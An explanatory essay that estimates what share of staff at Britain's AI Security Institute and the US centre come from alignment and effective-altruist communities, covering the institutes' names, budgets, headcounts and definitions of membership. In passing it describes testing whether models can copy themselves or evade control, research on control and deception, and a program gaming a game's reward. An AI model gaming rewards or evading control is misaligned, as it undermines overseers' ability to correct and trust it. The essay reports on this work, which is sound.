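# How Many AI Safety Institute Staff Come from the Alignment and Effective-Altruist Communities?

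## The institutes, the two communities and why the overlap matters

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises officials. Britain and the United States founded the first two in 2023, and Canada, Australia and several other countries have since set up their own. Some of the early recruits came from two overlapping communities. One is AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, especially those more capable than people, do what their developers and users intend. The other is effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Neither the British nor the American government has published the share of its institute's staff who came from either community, so any estimate has to rely on partial records.

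### What the institutes do

The British body, now the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI companies give it access to leading models before release, and its researchers test them then and again after launch. They try to establish, for example, how much a model could help with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute also gives away its Inspect testing software, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

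The institute lists alignment among its research areas, along with control, the study of how to oversee a system that may be somewhat misaligned. An institute with an alignment programme will employ alignment researchers, just as a public health agency employs epidemiologists. None of the listed areas requires staff to be effective altruists.

The American centre has a narrower set of tasks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in the foreign ones and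 helps industry write voluntary standards. In April 2026, for example, its staff evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Alignment does not appear on the task list by name, so the centre probably has fewer posts that only an alignment researcher could fill, though testing for covert behaviour draws on some of the same skills.

### Names, dates and budgets

The British institute began in late June 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, judging by its first progress report, which covered 11 weeks of work and which the AI Security Institute dates to 7 September. It was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and became the AI Safety Institute in November, around the international summit at Bletchley Park. By early February 2024, less than eight months after it began, its staff had started testing models before release. In February 2025 the government changed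 "Safety" to "Security" and put more weight on crime and national security. Alignment was still part of the programme. A year later the institute announced 60 grants for alignment research, through a scheme whose total funding, with partners, had reached £27 million.

President Biden's administration established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC News report. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift from long-term risk and public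 accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

The American centre's latest name came from an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its six official tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

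The institutes' names complicate any count of their staff. Someone who joined the British body in August 2023 and never left has worked there under four names. "AISI" on an old CV could mean the institute in London or the one in Washington, and an agreement the two signed in April 2024 provided for transfers of experts between them. Searching under one name will miss people, and searching under all of them without checking for duplicates may count someone twice.

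The institutes' budgets differ greatly. The British institute reports £66 million per financial year. That may soon change, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October, without saying how many years the money would cover. In the United States, Congress set aside $10 million for the centre within $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked for more. The $10 million is a ceiling, since the explanatory statement to the spending bill, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, uses the words "up to". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. The percentage of staff who come from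 the two communities means less in a small team, because one hire or resignation among 20 people moves it by about five points.

### Alignment research and effective altruism

Alignment research is the older of the two communities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff came to argue that a machine far more capable than people might cause a disaster by achieving a badly specified goal. They worked mostly in mathematics and philosophy. Machine-learning researchers came to the problem in the 2010s, when they saw small versions of it in their own systems. For example, a program that earns reward for points in a game may find a way to collect points without playing the game as its designers intended. By the end of that decade, OpenAI and DeepMind both had teams working on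 the problem.

Effective altruism began with charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The founders treated giving as a calculation of lives saved, or good done, per dollar.

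Part of the movement then applied the same calculations to the far future. They argued that if a catastrophe ended humanity, the loss would include everyone who would otherwise have lived afterwards, so making one even slightly less likely may do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. Many of them thought advanced AI was the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. Critics object that nobody can measure the probabilities this argument depends on. Many effective altruists still work on malaria or the treatment of farm animals and have nothing to do with AI.

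Shared funding and career paths linked the two communities. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the largest funder of both alignment and effective-altruist organisations. Advisers within the effective-altruist movement steered graduates towards work on AI risk. Nolan and Forlini write that many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many of those were drawn to safety work.

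Giving What We Can belongs only to effective altruism, because it promotes donations and does no alignment research. Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2021, belongs to both communities, since it studies how to align and control AI systems and has drawn much of its money from Open Philanthropy. MIRI belongs only to alignment by origin, as it started nine years before Giving What We Can, but it later took Open Philanthropy grants and some of its staff were effective altruists. Employment at MIRI in 2018 therefore doesn't show whether someone belonged to effective altruism, whereas in 2005 the movement did not yet exist.

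### The reasons for asking

One reason the overlap matters is historical. Britain built a testing programme within months, in a field where the civil service had almost no experience. Outside government, people who had tested a leading model for dangerous abilities worked mainly at AI companies and a few non-profits and universities, and a good number had ties to alignment or effective altruism. If the institutes needed those recruits, then private donors had in effect funded the training of a government workforce, and countries without a similar pool would struggle to copy Britain. But if the recruits were only the quickest to apply, governments could have hired security specialists, academics and software engineers and reached much the same point somewhat later.

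The early record fits either account. The recruits the British institute announced in its first months included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford and Cambridge. None of these was founded for alignment or effective-altruist work, which seems to favour the view that the ordinary labour market would have been enough. But many effective altruists had moved to OpenAI and DeepMind, so a recruit from either company might or might not belong to that group.

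The political reason is accountability. Public bodies answer to elected governments, and a small movement that held many of their posts could shape policy without first persuading the public. The movement is also unrepresentative of the population. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were male, and the average age was 32. Officials in the Trump administration, who have attacked effective altruism by name, regard it as a source of pressure for regulation they oppose. One reply is that all expert staff bring outlooks from their backgrounds into government, including former intelligence officers and former employees of AI companies, and few people ask what share of an institute those groups make up.

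The share of staff from these communities cannot settle the historical question, because it doesn't show who would otherwise have filled their posts. Suppose that 30 of an institute's 100 staff had a community background. If almost all of them had been chosen over equally able candidates from elsewhere, the institute would have lost little without them. Now suppose that only three had such a background, but that they designed the first tests and recruited everyone else. Their contribution would have been decisive even though they made up only 3% of staff. Telling these cases apart requires information about the rejected applicants, the posts that stayed empty and the order in which people arrived.

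A head count also doesn't measure influence. Thirty people might write test software to a specification set by career civil servants, or they might choose which risks the institute examines. Some posts carry much more influence than others. The British institute's chief technology officer, for example, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Influence also depends on what an institute can require developers to do. The American centre works with developers through voluntary agreements, so its staff can influence them only through test results, standards and advice.

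Some influence also comes from outside the institutes, where a staff count would miss it. The 26 organisations that lobbied Congress for the American centre's budget included FAR.AI, a research group that works on alignment, as well as the software company Workday and a software trade association. There is also no agreed benchmark for what share of staff from these communities would be fair. If two-fifths of the qualified applicants for technical posts came from them, the same share of technical staff would be no sign of favouritism, but that share in a finance team would need explaining.

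The number still matters because the stronger claims on both sides depend on it. It would be hard to argue that the movement had filled the institutes with its members if the share were only a few per cent, or that governments had barely drawn on these communities if it were above half.

### The calculation

The quantity at issue is a simple fraction:

**share = people with a community background ÷ staff counted**

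People disagree about whom to count as coming from these communities and which staff to include in the total. A strict count includes people who have publicly called themselves effective altruists or held a paid post at an organisation founded for alignment or effective-altruist work. A broader count adds people whom such organisations trained or funded, and people who did alignment research anywhere, including at AI companies. The total can be all staff or only technical staff, meaning the researchers and engineers who build and run tests or do research.

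These choices can affect the result more than any new fact about the people. Suppose an institute has 80 staff, 50 of them technical. Ten meet the strict definition and 25 meet the broad one, and all of them do technical work. The strict definition gives 12.5% of all staff, while the broad one gives 50% of technical staff. A critic and a defender of the institute could each quote one of these figures accurately.

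Even who counts as staff is unclear. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the American centre offered outside experts federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations through non-profits. Only the federal jobs clearly make someone an employee. According to the Reuters report, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two officials. Anyone counting the centre's staff would have to choose whether to include those three, and nobody had disclosed their names.

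That last difficulty affects both the numerator and the denominator, because many people at both institutes have no public record of their job or of what they did before it. An analyst who leaves them out assumes that they resemble the colleagues whose careers are public. The possible share ranges from the figure with all of them counted as outsiders to the figure with all of them counted as members of the two communities.

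## What counts as an alignment or effective-altruist background

Even with a full CV for everyone on an institute's staff, two careful readers could disagree about how many came from these communities. Neither community keeps a membership list, and many people have had only slight contact with one, through a summer programme or a single grant. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the history of the donors and organisations that try to reduce extreme risks from AI, and warns that broad descriptions of such groups "inevitably oversimplify and mischaracterize" many of the people in them. A useful count therefore needs rules that would lead different readers of the same CVs to the same number.

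Five kinds of tie could count as an alignment or effective-altruist background: calling oneself an effective altruist, holding a paid post at a community organisation, receiving training or a grant from one, doing alignment research, and having social ties to the community, such as through conferences and forums. Any such tie has to predate the person's first day at the institute. Otherwise, anyone the British institute assigned to its alignment programme would count as having a community background because of that work.

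### Five possible markers

Self-description is the most direct marker. It applies when someone has said publicly, under their own name, that they are an effective altruist, and a blog post, interview or forum profile would show it. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, plainly meets it. Nanda (2025), in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, wrote: "I still identify as an effective altruist, not EA adjacent." ("EA adjacent" is the usual phrase for people close to the movement who don't use its name.)

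Counting people who call themselves effective altruists wrongly includes those whose altruism has nothing to do with AI, such as a donor to malaria charities, and those who used the name at 20 but dropped it by 25. It also misses people who share the movement's outlook but never say so. People also use different standards for applying the name to themselves. In reply to *You can just leave EA*, an essay on the movement's online forum, one reader claimed the name because they were committed to finding the best way to help others, but did not accept the essay's stricter standard. The marker is still worth keeping because it relies on what people say about themselves rather than on other people's guesses.

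A paid post is easier to check, because staff pages and professional profiles would show it. It counts if the person held a salaried job, in any role, at an organisation founded for alignment or effective-altruist work. Redwood Research and MIRI qualify, as do METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The RAND Corporation has taken Open Philanthropy's money but doesn't qualify, because it is decades older than either community. A job at Oxford should count if it was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was founded in 2005 to study threats to human survival, but not if it was in the engineering department.

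Anthropic is the hardest organization to classify. Its founders left OpenAI intending to pay more attention to safety, and some of its early investors were close to effective altruism, but its business is selling AI models. The strict definition works better if Anthropic counts as an AI company, because otherwise even an accountant there would count as having a community background. Readers who disagree can count Anthropic as a community organization, which will raise the strict figure.

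The paid-post marker wrongly includes people such as a web developer who joined a charity for the salary. It also misses most of the movement. In the 2024 EA Survey, only 28.7% of respondents named full-time work on an important cause as their main way of doing good, and some of them will have worked for universities, companies or governments. It is still the best single marker, because a job has dates and an employer who can confirm it.

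Training and grants bring in people at an earlier stage. Someone qualifies by completing a selective, full-time programme run by a community organisation, or by being the named recipient of a grant from a community funder. Programmes often list their graduates, and the larger funders publish their grants. This support can be decisive for a person's later work. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, began alignment research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist fund. He then paused his PhD to join MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced alignment researchers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, he says that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS.

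A grant to an established laboratory is a much weaker tie, though critics sometimes treat one as significant. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought effective altruism might have influenced how AI Impacts, a group with funding from the movement, framed a survey's questions about existential risk. That suspicion is reasonable for a group that depends on such money, but less so for a professor with a dozen funders, whom the marker would also include.

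Short online courses shouldn't count as training. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by an effective altruist, describes meeting several graduates of a BlueDot Impact course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

The training marker also misses the influences people mention most. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most shaped their careers. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences, and a fifth listed 80,000 Hours. Neither usually leaves a public trace. The sample was haphazard, and Open Philanthropy had funded some of the programmes it asked about, so the percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole.

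Alignment research is the most important marker in the broad definition. It covers anyone who published work presented as alignment research before joining an institute, or whose public job title was alignment researcher. The evidence would come from papers, author pages and conference programmes. If the aim is to find members of a community, the marker wrongly includes people who did the work purely as a job. It misses policy and operations staff, as well as company researchers whose work stayed internal. Deciding whether a paper counts also takes judgement, because one on why image classifiers fail might use the word "alignment" in its introduction only to help win a grant.

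Neither definition uses social ties, which are real but a poor marker. In the 2023 survey, 12% of respondents named effective-altruist conferences among their top four influences. But attendance lists are mostly private, and forum accounts are often pseudonymous. The visible records include the wrong people, such as critics who post on the forum to disagree and outside experts invited to speak. Using social ties would also count people for their friends, housemates and spouses.

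### What surveys show about the boundary

The EA Survey is the closest thing effective altruism has to a census. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, from Rethink Priorities, reports its 2024 results on priorities. The 2,078 respondents chose to answer after finding the survey through links shared by the movement's organisations, websites and members. Weighting can't make them a representative sample, because nobody knows how many effective altruists there are or what those who didn't respond are like. The least involved are probably the least likely to reply. About 1,900 people answered the question on gender in 2024, compared with more than 3,200 in 2022, and it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from people leaving the movement and how much from people skipping the survey.

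The survey grades people by engagement and leaves them to choose their own grade. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, gives the wording that the 2020 EA Survey used:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No engagement | Has heard of effective altruism but doesn't follow it |
| Mild | A few articles, videos or events, or about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website |
| Moderate | For example, subscribes to the 80,000 Hours podcast or regularly attends a local group |
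| Considerable | For example, has been to an EA Global conference, applied for career coaching or organised a meetup |
| High | Heavily involved, perhaps helping to lead a group or working at an effective-altruist organisation |

This five-level scale has no clear line between outsiders and insiders. Someone who went to one conference and applied for career coaching could reasonably choose the fourth level, yet have no job, grant or publication that a researcher could find. Engagement still predicts which causes people care about far better than anything else the survey measures, according to Rethink Priorities. In 2024, 12.8% of respondents in the top two levels also gave government and policy as their main career strategy, compared with 7.2% of the others.

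The wording of the question also matters. An earlier EA Survey asked people who accepted the movement's basic ideas whether they could, "however loosely", be described as effective altruists. 2,582 said yes and 302, about one in ten, said no. A stricter question would presumably have produced more refusals. One reader of the results said they would never answer yes if asked whether they identified as an effective altruist, because it sounded presumptuous.

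People can be hard to classify even for someone who knows them. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on long-term risks or interested in doing so. Rose sorted the respondents by type of work, using their answers and what Open Philanthropy already knew about them. About 15% had clear interests in two or more areas, and Rose often found the choice between categories "pretty arguable". A stranger who relies on professional profiles is unlikely to do better.

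We have less survey evidence on how many alignment researchers consider themselves effective altruists. The closest is *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In 2024, the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. It aimed the second survey at people who weren't doing technical alignment work, so comparing the two samples can't show how many people belong to both groups.

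The results suggest that "alignment researcher" isn't just another name for "effective altruist". About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive to some extent, against 55% of the alignment researchers. The effective altruists put more weight on compassion and the alignment researchers more on liberty. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and nearly nine to one among the alignment researchers. But AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a site where much of the early discussion of alignment took place. An alignment researcher at a company who reads neither site would probably never have seen the survey, and such researchers are the hardest to classify.

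### Why people with close ties decline the name

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and its most famous adherent, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, another essay on the movement's forum, argues that many people with long ties to the movement then began calling themselves "adjacent" out of fear, though their views had changed little.

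Readers of the essay offered other reasons for avoiding the name. Some people disagree with effective altruists about AI, above all about whether anyone should be building it. Others accept the ideas but dislike the culture, which they expect strangers to associate with the name. One commenter suspected that people mainly want to look objective, since others discount the judgement of anyone who belongs to a team. An official who tests companies' products has more reason than most to want this. Another commenter recalled being one of many people in Britain who worked in the movement's fields but didn't use the name even before 2020. If so, counts based on self-description would have missed some British recruits well before FTX's collapse gave people a reason to hide the connection.

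American officials have since had a stronger reason to avoid the effective-altruist label. Nolan and Forlini report that in September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media, and that its research chief called the movement's ideology "dangerous". A federal employee who publicly adopted the label that month would have risked their career.

Critics still get annoyed when people refuse the label, as they did with Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When *Wired* asked her about effective altruism, she said that she was no expert on it and added, "I don't identify with that terminology." *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a forum post from March 2025, contrasted this answer with her marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that January. The post has a point about how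 frankly the company describes its links to the movement, but Karnofsky's career can't show whether Amodei calls herself an effective altruist.

Concealment means hiding or denying a fact, for example by leaving a job at Redwood Research off a form that asks for every past employer. Someone who lists the job but doesn't call themselves an effective altruist isn't concealing anything. Their motives for refusing the label are harder to judge, sometimes even for them. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* admitted that status, job prospects and a wish to be persuasive might all be reasons for keeping a distance from effective altruism, and that it was hard to tell which mattered. But if refusing the label counted as evidence of membership, nobody could ever show that they weren't a member. A count should therefore record people's jobs without trying to judge why they refuse the label.

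### The two definitions and an invented team

The strict definition uses self-description and paid posts, and the broad one adds the training, grant and research markers. Someone with several markers still counts once.

Suppose an institute has a team of ten, and that a researcher knows everything relevant about their careers:

| Team member | Marker met | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who spent two years at METR | Paid post | Yes | Yes |
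| Engineer from a bank whose old blog says "I'm an effective altruist" | Self-description | Yes | Yes |
| Academic whose laboratory took one Open Philanthropy grant | Grant | No | Yes |
| Company alignment researcher with no movement ties | Alignment research | No | Yes |
| Graduate of a ten-week alignment fellowship | Training | No | Yes |
| Security specialist who went to two effective-altruist conferences | Social ties | No | No |
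| Intelligence officer worried about AI | None | No | No |
| Biologist from a public health laboratory | None | No | No |
| Career civil servant | None | No | No |
| Programmer from a games company | None | No | No |

The share of staff with an alignment or effective-altruist background is 20% under the strict definition and 50% under the broad one. Counting only self-description would give 10%, as would counting only paid posts. Adding social ties to the broad definition would raise the share to 60%.

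Some of these classifications are debatable. The rule includes the academic because they ran the laboratory and were the grant's named recipient, even if the money paid for one doctoral student and the academic has never met an effective altruist. If the rule counted only grants that helped the recipient enter the field, as Hobbhahn's did, the broad share would be 40%. If the engineer had never written that blog post, the strict count would exclude them and the strict share would be 10%, even though their views and work would be the same.

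Under the broad definition, 50% of the team has had some contact with either community or its field of research. That is a much weaker claim than membership, so it would also be wrong to report the 50% as the share of effective altruists. Only the engineer has identified as one, and the careers of the METR tester and the other three don't show whether they would. Real staff are even harder to classify because their records have gaps, as is the case for the British institute's leaders, discussed below.

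### Background, belief and the word "alignment"

The intelligence officer may be more frightened of AI than anyone else on the team, but still has no community background under either definition. Excluding the officer is correct, because a marker based on worry would count most of the public as part of the movement. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

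A person's background also doesn't show what they believe now. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Their careers still meet the strict definition, even if their views have changed. Active effective altruists also differ in how much AI concerns them. Those in AE Studio's sample rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, though they expected other effective altruists to put AI first. A count of backgrounds can therefore help show where an institute found its recruits, but it is weak evidence of how they would interpret a test result or which risks they would study.

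Alignment research may also no longer indicate membership of any community. In the early years it usually did, because hardly anyone outside a small circle did the work. Even the companies had links to that circle. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. But large companies now advertise alignment jobs, and an engineer can move into one from another team without having read Yudkowsky. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, many more of the people doing important work on AI safety before around 2023 had come to it through effective altruism, while newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that will fade as the AI safety movement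 grows.

A researcher at a company may have a long history with these communities that the job doesn't reveal. Nanda found LessWrong at 14, joined the effective-altruist group at Cambridge, took career advice from 80,000 Hours and interned at the Future of Humanity Institute, all before his first permanent job in the field, at Anthropic. A CV that began with that job would make him look like an ordinary industry researcher. The broad definition should therefore include company alignment researchers, without assuming that they share his background.

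It is better to show company alignment researchers as a separate group within the broad count, with the year each began alignment work. For the invented team, that means reporting 50% with the company researcher and 40% without. The year matters because someone who started in 2016 very probably knew the older community, while someone who started in 2025 may have had no contact with it. For the same reason, alignment research is stronger evidence of ties to that community for people who joined the British institute in 2023 than for its newest recruits.

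## Which staff are counted

Classifying people's careers shows how many staff come from these communities, but working out their share also requires the total number of staff. Britain's AI Security Institute usually gives a figure for technical staff only. Its website lists "100+ technical staff" and then its policy, operations and strategy teams, with no number for those teams. Policy staff turn test results into advice for ministers and allied governments, strategy staff help choose what the institute works on, and operations staff handle work such as recruitment and finance.

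The number of technical staff is easily mistaken for the total. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". That could be the total only if almost everyone there were technical, so the newspaper probably had the technical figure. This error would change the estimated share of staff with a community background. If 20 of 100 technical staff had such a background and none of 50 other staff did, the share would be 20% of technical staff but only 13% of all staff.

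### Headcounts since 2023

The original taskforce was created in April 2023, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. At the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State on AI policy, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That autumn the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, available on the website Parallel Parliament.

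*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), dated 5 February 2024, reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The number had passed 30 by May. The AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff by March 2026, and DSIT (2026) repeated that figure in its annual report in July.

The early figures are for "technical researchers" and the later ones for "technical staff", which may include software engineers whom the earlier counts left out. Some of the apparent growth could come from this change of label. Even so, well over half of the technical staff in 2026 must have joined after May 2024, so what we know about the founding team is weak evidence about the current one.

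The closest official figures to a staff total for the institute also include other teams. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer from February 2024 (Bhatti, 2024), put the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together at roughly 200 officials. Subtracting the 23 researchers leaves about 177 people, an unknown number of whom worked at the institute. Two years later, DSIT advertised for a director general to lead 500 staff, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. The job covered the institute, AI regulation, online safety and other areas, so 500 is a very loose upper limit on the institute's staff.

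Ministers have given staff totals for similar units, so one should be obtainable for the institute. Clark (2024), in *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the Incubator, another government AI team, had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff out of a planned 70. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, answered a question about another unit's staff by grade. An answer to the same question about the institute, with technical and other staff counted separately, would provide the total needed to calculate what share come from the two communities.

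It is less clear which department would have to answer. GOV.UK places the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own website still places it in DSIT, so anyone looking for its staff may need to check both departments' next accounts.

### People who are not ordinary employees

The chair, Hogarth, is a public appointee. According to transparency data from DSIT, he has served a series of fixed terms under a code of conduct for board members. The institute also has an external advisory board, which in May 2024 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Board members may influence the institute's plans, but they are not its staff.

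Secondees are harder to classify. According to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, they work at the institute temporarily while still belonging to another organisation, which may keep paying them. A secondee from an alignment non-profit might do the same work as an institute employee. In 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to create secondment routes between their institutes, so one person could appear in both countries' totals. The simplest solution is to report secondees on a separate line, and to do the same for contractors who work in the institute's teams.

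The count should exclude partner organisations and grant holders. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partners, including Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. Some partners helped to build its tests, but their employees answer to their own managers. Including grant holders could greatly distort the result. Suppose 20 of 100 technical staff have a community background. Adding one researcher for each of the institute's 60 alignment grants would raise the share from 20% to 50% if all 60 had done alignment research before, even though nobody had joined the institute.

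Temporary staff belong in the count because they are civil servants, even if their contracts run out after two years. The institute has many of them. Civil service jobs normally require open competition, but the Civil Service Commission allows exceptions. The institute asked for help in 2024 because leading AI specialists expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let the institute fill a set number of posts of a given type without seeking permission for each person. Candidates still face several technical and behavioural interviews.

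### What the jobs require

Community backgrounds are probably more common in some teams than in others, because the teams recruit from different professions. In its May 2025 advertisement for someone to manage its alignment researchers, the AI Security Institute asked for "broad knowledge of existing approaches to alignment", practical experience with large language models and a record of managing strong research or engineering teams (*Research Manager*, 2025). People mostly learn about approaches to alignment by doing alignment research or working with people who do. Many good candidates would therefore meet the broad definition, though someone who had learned the subject at an AI company might not meet the strict one.

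The same advertisement describes a team of complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists as well as machine-learning scientists. A university mathematician who joined to work on a problem in complexity theory might never have read an alignment paper before, so even the alignment team could have many members from outside both communities.

Other posts draw on different careers. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute began a hiring push in July 2025 for experts on criminals' use of AI. Security companies, the police and intelligence agencies are the obvious places to find them. The AI Security Institute's *Talent Partner* (2025) lists recruitment and communication among the skills for a post in its recruitment team.

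I would expect fewer recruits from the two communities in biology and policy too, but with less confidence.

Effective altruists have long funded work on engineered pandemics, and some of the movement's most committed members plan careers in government. Job advertisements also show what the institute asked for but not whom it hired.

Job titles also don't reliably show what someone works on. In early 2024 the institute planned to place its research engineers across all its research teams, according to an advertisement on WiredGov. The chemistry and biology vacancy on the AI Security Institute's jobs page in October 2026 was for a senior software engineer. The red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has its own alignment group alongside groups for misuse and control, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*. Counting only the main alignment team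 would miss that group.

If the share of staff with a community background differs between teams, the overall share can change as some teams grow faster than others. For example, an institute might have 100 technical staff, with such a background for 14 of the 20 in alignment and eight of the other 80. The overall share is 22%. If the institute then hires 50 security specialists, five of them with a community background, the share falls to 18%, even though nobody has left.

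### Staff in post, past staff and new hires

A count of staff can cover everyone working at the institute on one day (the stock), everyone who joined during a year (the flow), or everyone it has ever hired. Reports often don't make clear which they mean. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute had "onboarded" 23 technical researchers, which could mean that 23 had joined since the start or were still there. In the same report he announced that David Krueger, an academic who had helped set up the taskforce, was returning to his university work, and that Rumman Chowdhury, named as a research director in October, would collaborate in other ways. A list compiled from the institute's announcements would include both of them, but a later staff list would not.

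The following example, in which nobody leaves, uses invented numbers, though the sizes are close to those of the British technical staff in early 2024 and 2026.

| People counted | Total | With a community background | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25 hires | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Next 100 hires | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Everyone in post afterwards | 125 | 25 | 20% |

The share of staff from the two communities falls from 40% to 20%, while their number rises from 10 to 25. If the second group arrived over two years, with 50 people each year, and ten of the first year's hires and five of the second year's came from the two communities, the share among the latest year's hires would be only 10%.

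Departures can raise or lower the share of current staff with a community background. If all of the first 25 left, 15 of the remaining 100 staff would have that background, or 15%. If 25 people without it left instead, the share would be 25%. In both cases, the share of everyone ever hired would still be 20%.

A staff list from two years ago may be badly out of date, because turnover at the British institute could be high. The New York Times reported that some staff regard their time there as a government "tour of duty", after turning down far higher pay at AI companies. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments to the institute between April and October 2025, all to temporary 24-month posts. The department would need the Commission's approval to extend such a post, although there is also a route to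 a permanent job.

That list is useful because it gives new hires' names and job titles, but it isn't a fair sample. It covers only people whose grade or salary reached a high threshold, and it omits anyone whose name the government kept confidential. One of the 15 was the head of alignment. Most of the others were researchers and software engineers with no particular risk in their titles, and a few, such as the chief information security officer, fall outside a narrow definition of technical staff.

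Records contain less information about who the lower-paid recruits are. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request shows that the institute took on five technical staff by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024, four of them below the grade of most civil service team leaders.

DSIT withheld their names as personal data, so nobody can look up their earlier careers. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a slightly earlier request says that the number of exceptions that summer was typical for the department, and that many of the recent ones were for technical posts at the institute. Anyone relying on published names would see mainly the better-paid recruits.

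### Weighting by seniority

In a plain count, a research director and a new software engineer count equally. Some people would rather give senior staff more weight because they have more influence. Hogarth's "core KPI", or main performance measure, for the institute was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. On that measure, one researcher with eight years' experience counts as much as four with two years each.

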